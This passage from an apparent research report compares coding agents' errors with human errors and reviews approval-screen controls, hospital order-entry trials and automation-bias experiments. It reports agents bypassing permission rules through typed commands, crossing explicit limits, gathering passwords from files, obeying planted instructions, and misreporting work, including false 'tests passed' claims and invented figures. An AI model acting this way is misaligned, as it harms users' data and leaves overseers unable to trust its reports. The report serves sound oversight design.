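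Rules based on the wording of commands also failed. An agent barred from deleting a file with its built-in tool can often delete it with a typed command, and blocking that command leaves dozens of others with the same effect. Zhong and colleagues counted 77 reports in which typed commands bypassed the rules on built-in tools. A person can get around a rule the same way, but usually knows they are doing it.

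These counts show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report, and people are more likely to blog about a wiped drive than about a misplaced file. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, do not show which product is safer, because the study does not adjust for how many people use each.

Comparing the reports with complete session logs shows how strong this selection can be. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 recorded sessions with coding agents. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. About 90.5% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Just 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage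 that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues classed 40% of cases as unrecoverable, among those where they could tell whether the harm was recoverable.

The session logs also give a better picture of ordinary errors:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
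| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

An episode can fall under more than one heading. Tang and colleagues also found that the number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes. Their data include only errors that developers mentioned in conversation logs they made public. Malformed commands probably occur more often than the table shows, because a failed command usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again before the developer comments.

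### Fast work in large pieces

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four agents with qualified freelancers on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three freelancers hired for each task. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. Across all the tasks, their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. An agent that works more than eight times as fast as a person and fails more often produces flawed work at a much higher hourly rate. The agents used 2025 models, and newer ones probably succeed more often.

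On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions than the human operators. Together, the two figures imply that an agent performed about a third as many recorded actions per minute as a person. Part of the gap comes from the recording, which broke human work into clicks and short phrases, while an agent could write an entire file in one action. A reviewer may therefore receive a single agent request containing work that would take a human operator hours.

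People working on screen see each result as it appears, so they can correct errors as they go. Wang, Shao and colleagues observed that workers made more separate checks when a program produced the result. The researchers also found that people who handed an entire task to an AI tool took 17.7% longer than people working without AI, partly because they had to check and repair its output. The study's percentages suggest that this figure is based on only about three people's work.

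The volume of actions is clearer in long coding sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted 355,942 actions in 5,851 sessions, with a median of 59 per session. Tang and colleagues also used many of these sessions. Only 1,148 actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and many of those were probably wanted. A reviewer who had to approve every action would see about 300 others for each one that matched.

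### The same error in many copies

A company can run hundreds of copies of one model. If a phrase leads one copy to choose the wrong branches, the others may well make the same mistake, whereas employees are more likely to interpret the phrase differently from one another.

There is little direct evidence on how AI agents' mistakes differ from human operators'. In one task studied by Wang, Shao and colleagues, freelancers and AI agents designed a company's web page. Two of the three freelancers made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents designed only for laptops. The agents came from different developers but relied largely on two families of models. One web page and a handful of workers cannot establish a general pattern. Tang and colleagues found that an error in one session was associated with a higher chance of an error in the next session on the same project,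 up from 33.6% to 51.9%. Malformed commands were especially likely to recur. But those sessions shared a codebase and, presumably, often a developer, so the project itself may have caused the repetition.

People's errors are not fully independent either. If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong at random, they would both err on the same field less than once in 100,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is 0.14%, more than 150 times higher. The two rates come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but one likely explanation is that an illegible form can mislead both typists. A vague instruction could mislead two people, or two agents, in much the same way. Whether copies of one model make this problem much worse remains largely unmeasured.

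### Accounts that do not match the work

AI agents write plans before they act and reports when they finish, and reviewers often rely on both. These texts can present a mistake as correct, whereas a typist who enters the wrong digit does not usually justify it in writing.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these texts with logs that the agents did not write. On average, a final report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the session. A language model given only the report scored about 0.2 out of 1 at reconstructing which types of action the agent had taken. Any useful summary leaves out most of the details, and the study did not compare the agents' reports with reports by people. But the reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code, so a reviewer cannot treat a thin report as a sign that the work went badly.

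They also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan when the agent has done something else. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

drift = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it once and edits it twice. If the agent reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests, all three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

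Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Drift increased as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, but part of that correlation follows from how drift is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift cannot be above zero. The maximum possible drift rises as the log departs from the plan. The correlation therefore overstates how much agents' reporting itself changes.

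The study could not establish how often the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 claims and accepted too many of the agents' claims, so they drew no conclusion from its overall figure. The individual cases are still informative. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files. In another, the agent reported submitting a code change for review, but the log contained no such action.

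In a more serious example from the comparison with freelancers, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. It could not read the images, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. An approval request that relies on the agent's own description may therefore repeat the error that the reviewer needs to find.

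### Harm spread over several steps

The agent that searched for credentials shows how steps that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. Reading a settings file is ordinary work, and Claude Code allows file reads without asking. The danger arises only when the agent collects passwords from several files and uses one that the user never meant it to have. A reviewer who sees the actions one at a time may have no reason to object before the last one, and even that can look like a normal login.

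An early misunderstanding can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of wrong diagnoses to agents acting before they had gathered enough information. For example, an agent may blame temporary files for a fault that lies elsewhere. Clearing those files and rebuilding the program would then be sensible steps based on a mistaken diagnosis.

During long tasks, agents also make an error close to a human lapse. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the program running it compresses the earlier part, and the user's instructions may be lost. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 reports. They note that a better model alone cannot fix this, because the instructions are no longer there to follow. The freelancers, unlike the agents, often reread their instructions during long tasks.

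How much harm builds up this way is unclear, because neither Zhong and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues counted the steps that led to each error. Hossain and colleagues tested such sequences in an experiment. People can also do damage in small steps, sometimes on purpose, as when an employee splits a large purchase into several orders to stay below a spending limit.

### Where the two profiles overlap

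Agents do make slips, as Norman defines them. In one of the 27 reports of incorrect tool use, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's home folder in typed commands. The agent did not mark it as a plain character, so the command deleted the home folder. In another report, a misplaced quotation mark led to the loss of an entire drive. A single slip can do more damage in a typed command than in a form, where the worst outcome is usually one wrong field.

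Coding records also contain little evidence about clicking. The agents that Wang, Shao and colleagues studied preferred to write programs even for design tasks, and they had trouble recognising objects in images. An agent that operates a screen has to work out from an image where to click, so it can hit the wrong button even when it understands the task. Such agents are likely to make slips more often than agents that type commands.

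People also exceed their authority. Reason classed deliberate rule-breaking as a separate kind of unsafe act, which he called a violation. The freelancers who made their web pages work on phones also did unrequested work, and the researchers counted it in their favour, whereas Tang and colleagues count it as overreach when an agent adds unrequested infrastructure to a program. The difference depends partly on whether the user wants the addition and how easily she can remove it. None of these studies gave people and agents the same instructions and permissions and then measured how often each exceeded them, so the claim that agents overreach more often than people remains untested.

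### Matching controls to errors

Designers can combine confirmation and undo with three other controls. A format limit restricts what a person or agent can enter, for example by offering only jobs the user owns. A scope check compares the action with what the user authorised. A preview shows what would change, such as which files would disappear.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that combines previews and undo. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the agent's goal, so only the user's final review could have caught them. The test was small, and the researchers were evaluating their own system, but it suggests that agents can correct some errors when they have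 accurate information about what their commands changed. Undo cannot help after an agent has leaked a password, so the file system requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

The pairings below follow from how each error arises. They are not measured success rates.

| Kind of error | Who tends to make it | Control most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or malformed command | People when typing; agents less often, but sometimes with severe results | Format limit; for commands, a preview of effects |
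| Right action on the wrong object | People using a screen; probably also agents that click | Confirmation that names the object; undo |
| Forgotten instruction | People; agents in long sessions | Scope check that software enforces |
| Misread request | Agents, especially after vague instructions; people too | Preview of effects, shown to the person who made the request |
| Overreach | Agents trying to finish a task; people, often knowingly | Scope check |
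| Misjudged reach | Both | Preview of effects; undo |
| Obeying planted instructions | Agents that read files or web pages; people who trust forged messages | Scope check; format limit on where data can go |
| False account of the work | Agents; the studies here did not measure people's reports | Display of actual effects, taken from a log the agent did not write |
| Harm spread over several steps | Both | Scope check and preview covering the whole task; undo for the whole session |

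## Experiments on input constraints, confirmation steps and feedback

Format limits, confirmation steps and undo can all protect a reviewer from giving an answer she did not intend. Most experiments on them come from medicine and general interface research, and did not involve people approving agents' actions. The largest trials took place in hospitals, where one misplaced click can order a drug for the wrong patient. A doctor placing an order usually knows which patient she means, so these trials mainly measure protection against slips. They offer little guidance on how to stop a reviewer from approving a harmful payment she believes is genuine.

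### Entering a number

A hospital drug pump delivers medicine at whatever rate a nurse enters. Some pumps have a numeric keypad, and others have keys that raise or lower the number on the display. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared the two designs. Twenty-two people entered the same 100 numbers on each, clicking on-screen keys with a mouse. Every number was between 0 and 10 and had a decimal point. The software repeated a key press on four of the last 17 entries to imitate a hardware fault called key bounce. An eye tracker recorded where people looked. The analysis left out four people, three of them because of poor eye-tracking data.

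| Average per person | Keypad | Up-and-down keys |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left uncorrected in 100 entries | 3.61 | 1.56 |
| Planted faults missed, out of four | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Time per entry | 1.65 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| Total time looking at the keys | 271 seconds | 186 seconds |
| Total time looking at the displayed number | 26 seconds | 553 seconds |

People using the keypad could read each digit on the key they were about to press, and they rarely looked at the display. With up-and-down keys, they had to watch the number to know when to stop, so they saw what the machine had registered, which may differ from what they meant to enter. The planted faults account for about 70% of the difference in uncorrected errors. Excluding those faults, people left 1.89 errors uncorrected with the keypad and 1.28 with the up-and-down keys. The up-and-down keys therefore mainly helped people notice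 wrong digits they had not entered themselves. A reviewer is in a similar position when an agent has filled in the amount.

The up-and-down keys took five times as long as the keypad, and Oladimeji and colleagues acknowledge that the slower pace may explain some of the accuracy. Keypad errors were also much larger, differing from the intended number by 70.91 on average, compared with 0.93 for the up-and-down keys. This was mainly because people left out the decimal point 28 times on the keypad, while the up-and-down design always displayed one.

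A second experiment complicates the result. Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2013), in *A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces*, had 33 students enter 20 numbers from hospital pump logs on each of five physical controls. The keypad was fastest, at 4.1 seconds per entry, including the time to read and confirm the number, and its users left fewer errors uncorrected than users of the dial or the up-and-down keys. However, the only number wrong by more than a factor of ten was entered on the keypad. The most accurate design had left and right keys to select a digit and up and down keys to change it. It took 8 seconds per entry, and nobody left an error uncorrected in 660 entries, although only its advantage over the dial was statistically significant. Telling half of the students to concentrate on accuracy and the others on speed made no significant difference to errors, but the groups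 were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Together, the experiments support drawing the user's eyes to the resulting number and showing which digit she is changing, but they don't justify replacing every keypad with arrows. A reviewer who corrects a payment from $48,250 to $4,825 can type the new amount, provided the screen then displays it in large type beside the old one. The software should also reject an entry with repeated decimal points, such as "4.825.0", instead of guessing what it means. Oladimeji and colleagues recommend this, citing earlier work by Thimbleby and Cairns on reducing tenfold errors.

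### Choosing a recipient

A wrong account number looks much like the right one, so it can be harder to notice than an amount that is ten times too high. Hospitals have the same problem with patient records. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest revision of a US safety guide for electronic records. The guide recommends check digits, which software calculates from the rest of a number to detect typing errors. A check digit can't detect a correctly typed number that belongs to the wrong person, so the guide also recommends showing patient photographs and making names on adjacent lines look different.

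Several studies measure wrong-patient orders by counting orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for another patient within the next ten minutes. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a before-and-after study that used this measure in a 50-bed newborn unit. After the hospital replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of such an order fell by 36%.

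Displaying patients' photographs may also reduce errors. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered 2.56 million orders and found that clinicians made significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which added no time to their work. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that orders for patients with photographs had 40% lower odds of being cancelled and reordered (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

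The 2016 edition of the US guide advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four and found that the stricter limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Clinicians who could open four usually placed orders with only one open, which limited the trial's power to detect a difference. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and the revised guide dropped the advice. A payment screen that locks a reviewer into one request could lead to similar workarounds if she needs to compare it with another.

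### Hard stops and harmful delay

A reviewer can dismiss a soft stop on screen, but not a hard stop. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that fell between the two. The blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. For one group of clinicians, the alert blocked orders for the combination unless the clinician took extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. The other group kept the existing arrangement, in which pharmacists intervened.

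Penn Medicine reports that nearly 2,000 clinicians took part and that their orders produced 342 alerts. The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the comparison group. After six months, the university's research ethics board ended the trial because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

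Clinicians in the near-hard-stop group changed course after 111 of 194 alerts, compared with about 26 expected at the comparison group's rate. The stop therefore changed about 85 orders, or 21 for each known delay. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those 21 drug combinations would have hurt a patient, but the trial's main measure was orders, not bleeding. Some patients may also have needed both drugs, so an override was not always an error.

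A designer choosing between a hard and a soft stop for an agent's actions can compare them with a version of the expected-value rule. The symbols keep their earlier meanings, and D is the loss from blocking or delaying a wanted action. If the two stops take the reviewer equally long, the hard stop is better when

p·(d_hard − d_soft)·L > (1 − p)·(f_hard − f_soft)·D

Suppose a hard stop raises the catch rate from 30% to 90% but also raises false vetoes from 3% to 20%, and a harmful action costs $1,000. If blocking a wanted action costs $50, the hard stop is better when more than 1.4% of the actions that trigger it are harmful. If blocking one costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 59%.

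According to HCPLive, Strom recommended using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects. A payment to an account that a company has identified as fraudulent would be a comparable case. But a supplier that changed its bank details yesterday may have had a good reason, and its bill may be urgent. Requiring a phone call to a number already on file would suit that case better than a hard stop, if someone is available to make the call.

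### Does confirmation become a habit?

Interface designers have argued for decades that confirmation boxes become useless because users dismiss them out of habit. In List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Aza Raskin explains that users come to perform the original action and the click on "Okay" as one gesture. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* gives the example of Apple's Safari browser, which asked for confirmation before closing a tab with unsent form data. Users learned to press Command-W and then immediately press Enter to dismiss the question.

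Raskin argues that louder warnings only make people hurry to dismiss them. He also doubts that typing helps. The game *Guild Wars* requires players to type a character's name before deleting it, and in his view they then concentrate on the typing instead of the decision. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, noted in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005) that there are several arguments against the extreme form of this position.

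In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 hospital clinicians to one of three versions of an ordering system. One showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a click to continue. Another blocked the order screen until the clinician entered the patient's initials, gender and age. The third had no extra step. Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the odds that an order was cancelled and reordered were 16% lower with the click, and 40% lower with the typed details, than with no extra step.

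Even the single click helped, so habit had not made it useless. Re-entry worked better, probably because clinicians had to recall details of the patient they had in mind, and the software could compare these with the open record. But with re-entry, clinicians still made about 60% as many errors as without it. The result also fits part of Raskin's criticism. Typing a character's name may reveal that the player has selected the wrong character, but it won't help her decide whether to delete the right one.

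*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry took 6.6 seconds in that trial, and describes an eight-week pilot of a similar step. In the pilot, the step took 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for practised users, and near-miss orders fell by 35%.

Another option is to make people wait before they can confirm. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) studied a dialog box that made clinicians in five emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 24.8% lower after two years. The researchers compared periods before and after the change and used other patients as a further comparison, but did not assign clinicians at random.

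Clinicians looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it added 2.1 minutes per shift and that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Because the box appeared so often, preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physician time. At the $46 an hour used earlier for a reviewer, that would cost $69 per error prevented. The time needed to prevent each error rises as errors become rarer. With Columbia's figure of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 and a 40% reduction, preventing one error would take nearly eight hours of re-entry if clinicians placed one order per session, and less if they placed several.

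All these estimates depend on a measure that counts only errors clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. In phone interviews, clinicians confirmed that 76% of the cancelled and reordered orders had been for the wrong patient. Unnoticed errors are the most likely to cause harm, and the safeguards may affect them differently.

The evidence for separating the "Approve" and "Refuse" buttons is less direct. The 2013 review by Oladimeji and colleagues cites research in which people performed better on touch screens with larger keys. Keeping the buttons apart and leaving neither preselected is therefore a reasonable precaution that adds almost no time to the review.

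### Undo, delay and actions that cannot be reversed

Raskin recommends undo instead of warnings. Gmail, for instance, deletes a message at once, then offers an undo link and keeps the message in the trash. A column from Microsoft argues that correcting the few real errors takes less effort than asking about every action. If three deletions in 1,000 are slips and each takes 30 seconds to undo, undoing them takes 90 seconds in total, while a two-second confirmation for every deletion takes more than half an hour.

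Undo is harder to provide when several people use the same material. A reader commenting on Raskin's essay described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared editor, and asked what undo should do if someone had already typed something in its place. An agent that deletes a shared branch could cause the same problem if colleagues start again from a different copy before anyone restores the deleted one.

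Nobody can undo giving a patient a drug, deleting the only copy of a file, publishing confidential information, leaking a password or sending an email that someone has already read. A payment can sometimes be recovered, but a refund is a new transaction that may need the recipient's cooperation, and a thief will have moved the money. Microsoft supports asking for confirmation in such cases, including when an action may be irreversible or expose confidential information.

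Software can also delay an irreversible action after the reviewer approves it, which gives her a short time to reverse her decision. Gmail's "undo send" does this by holding the message for several seconds, as Matuschak points out in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*. Clinicians' cancellations of wrong-patient orders show that people can notice a slip soon after making it. They don't show how long the delay should be, because the measure excludes orders that clinicians cancelled after ten minutes.

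### Letting the reviewer change the proposal

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied how being able to modify a statistical model's output affects people's willingness to use it. Participants estimated how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A model could make the same estimates from the same facts, but it was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Participants earned more if their official estimates were accurate.

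In the first experiment, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each estimate by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 estimates. A second experiment, with 816 participants, tested smaller adjustments. The share choosing the model was 71% with a limit of ten percentiles, 71% with five and 68% with two, compared with 47% when participants could change nothing. Those with the two-percentile limit changed estimates by an average of only 1.33 percentiles, so most of the appeal seems to have come from having some control.

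Participants who could make adjustments also performed better, but mainly because more of them used a model that was better than their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. An edit button could, however, make an approval screen less safe, because a reviewer who changes a small detail of a payment may become comfortable enough to approve one she should have refused. In the third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more likely to believe that it forecast better than they did, which gives some reason for concern.

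Seeing a proposal first can also pull the reviewer's answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's estimates and could change them freely gave answers that were 8.18 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.66 for people who made their own estimates without seeing the model's. About a third of the second group had chosen to be paid based on the model's estimates and had no financial incentive to make good ones themselves, so the difference may not be due to anchoring alone. Anchoring helped in this task because the model was fairly accurate. If an agent has misread an invoice, the same effect would pull the reviewer towards its error.

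Research on writing with AI suggests the same. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who edited AI suggestions often kept the central framing, and even suggestions they rejected influenced what they wrote next. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) gave authors abstracts without telling them whether a person or an AI had written them. On average they edited the AI-written abstracts less, but authors with doctorates edited them more. Light editing may mean that the text needed little work rather than that it was read carelessly. Still, the difference suggests that experienced people are less inclined to leave an AI draft as it is.

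*AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with AI comments attached to specific passages. With attached comments, writers made smaller, more selective changes and felt more in control, and the quality of their revisions was similar. The researchers were testing their own system, but the result supports letting a reviewer correct one field directly. If she had to ask the agent for a new version instead, she would need to check every field again.

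### Feedback after the answer

A reviewer who clicks "Approve" cannot tell from the click alone whether the software received her answer or whether the action has run. In the 2011 number-entry experiment, some people pressed "Next" twice and skipped an entry. On an approval screen, a second press could approve the next request before the reviewer has seen it. The software can prevent this by ignoring presses until the new request has been visible for a moment, and by immediately showing which request she has just answered.

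Feedback can also wrongly indicate that an input was received. Oladimeji and colleagues warn that a physical key may click without registering the press, so a digit goes missing. A screen that displays "Approved" before the server has received the answer has the same fault. Sound is a limited remedy. In an experiment that Oladimeji and colleagues cite, it improved accuracy only for small touch targets of 10 by 10 millimetres.

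Raskin also describes deleting the wrong event in Google Calendar and being unable to tell which event he had lost. A message that reads only "Action completed" would leave a reviewer in the same position. The states below are a design proposal based on these failures and on the need to stop or undo an action in time. The experiments did not test the set as a whole.

| State | Information for the reviewer | What she can do |
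|---|---|---|
| Received | Her answer and the exact action it covers | Change the answer, if the action has not started |
| Waiting | The time left before the action runs | Stop it |
| Running | The parts that have already run | Stop the rest, where possible |
| Finished | The actual result, from the system that carried out the action | Undo it, or contact someone who can limit the damage |
| Failed | What happened and what did not | Try again or abandon it |
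| Unknown | The last confirmed state and when it was recorded | Check the outcome before trying again |

The "unknown" state matters if a connection breaks after the reviewer approves a payment. If she assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If each approval has a unique number, the payment system can recognise a repeated instruction and ignore it.

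### A payment screen, step by step

Suppose an agent reads an invoice for $4,825.00 from a supplier, Harlow Print, but misplaces the decimal point and proposes to pay $48,250.00. Nobody has tested the following screen as a whole, but most of its parts are based on the findings above.

First, fixed rules check the payment before anyone sees it. They reject the payment if the recipient's account is on the company's fraud list. If the supplier's bank details have changed, they hold it until a colleague has called a known number. Harlow Print passes both checks.

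The screen then identifies the recipient by the supplier's full name, town and last payment. It takes these from the company's own records because a forged invoice could contain a convincing name and logo. If the records also include a Harlow Printing, the screen highlights the difference. To change the recipient, the reviewer chooses another approved supplier from a list instead of typing an account number.

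The amount needs a more careful check because it is ten times what the company usually pays this supplier. The screen displays the invoice and prompts the reviewer to type the total before it shows the agent's figure. She enters $4,825.00, and the software shows both figures with a note that the agent's is ten times higher. Typing the amount first keeps her from anchoring on the agent's number and directs her attention to the original document. If this took as long as re-entering a patient's details, checking all of 1,000 payments this way would take 110 minutes, and checking only the 50 most unusual would take five and a half.

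She can now correct the amount without sending the proposal back. The new figure appears in large type beside the old one, and the software repeats its checks on the edited payment. The approval button is labeled "Pay $4,825.00 to Harlow Print" and is well away from "Refuse". There is no "Are you sure?" box, since she has already checked the amount and the button shows the amount and recipient.

After the reviewer approves a payment, the software holds it for ten minutes and shows a countdown with a "Stop payment" button. Ten minutes is a starting point borrowed from the hospital measure, and the company should adjust it once it knows how soon reviewers tend to notice their slips. An urgent payment could skip the wait if a second person approves it. When the time runs out, the screen changes to "Sent to bank" and the stop button disappears. The screen changes to "Paid" only when the bank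 confirms the transfer. If no confirmation arrives, it shows an instruction to check with the bank before sending the money again.

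## Experiments on automation bias and on fast versus careful review

Format limits, countdowns and undo buttons do little to help a reviewer who accepts an agent's wrong figure without checking it. Psychologists studied this problem, called automation bias, in automated cockpits in the 1990s, and they divide it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from an automated system, such as an agent's proposal to delete a branch that colleagues still use. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a reviewer approves a payment to a changed bank account because no warning appeared.

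### A cockpit aid that was usually right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

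| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had to watch the gauges themselves missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

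The aid still improved the overall score. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. They would have been better off without the aid if an error on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much damage as an error on an ordinary event.

These students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Knowing the right procedure may not prevent errors either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later wrote that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire.

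### Newer experiments with AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to checking an agent's work. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

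People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors where the number was in the right place but broke a rule about what to count, even though the rules were on the screen. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the rule-breaking errors resemble an agent's overreach, because a reviewer has to apply a rule to decide whether the user authorised deleting a branch, while a misspelled branch name is visible at a glance.

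A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. Attitudes mattered more. Participants who viewed AI and automation favourably let more errors through, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct values. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude questions. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the misses the suggestions caused.

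*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared judgements with and without AI. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

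One method of DNA testing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's advice and got the answer wrong. In 29 others, the advice corrected an expert who had been wrong. The experts' estimates were still closer to the true percentage on average when they had the AI's estimate, so advice can reduce the average error without improving the decisions that depend on the threshold.

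The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. This error could not occur in those cases, so the rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. However, some experts would have changed their answers on a second look even without AI, and the study had no group that judged the images twice without it.

Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent: there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. They did get larger. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the researchers did not test that difference statistically because there were so few cases. They had firmer evidence on how much the experts relied on the AI, which they calculated as

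reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more when rushed and another in which they relied on it less. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and those more confident in their assisted answers relied on it more.

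Experience and a stake in the outcome may partly explain why experiments on automation bias differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine paid online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earn more by finishing quickly. A programmer who will have to repair any damage herself probably checks more carefully than these workers.

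### Habituation to repeated warnings

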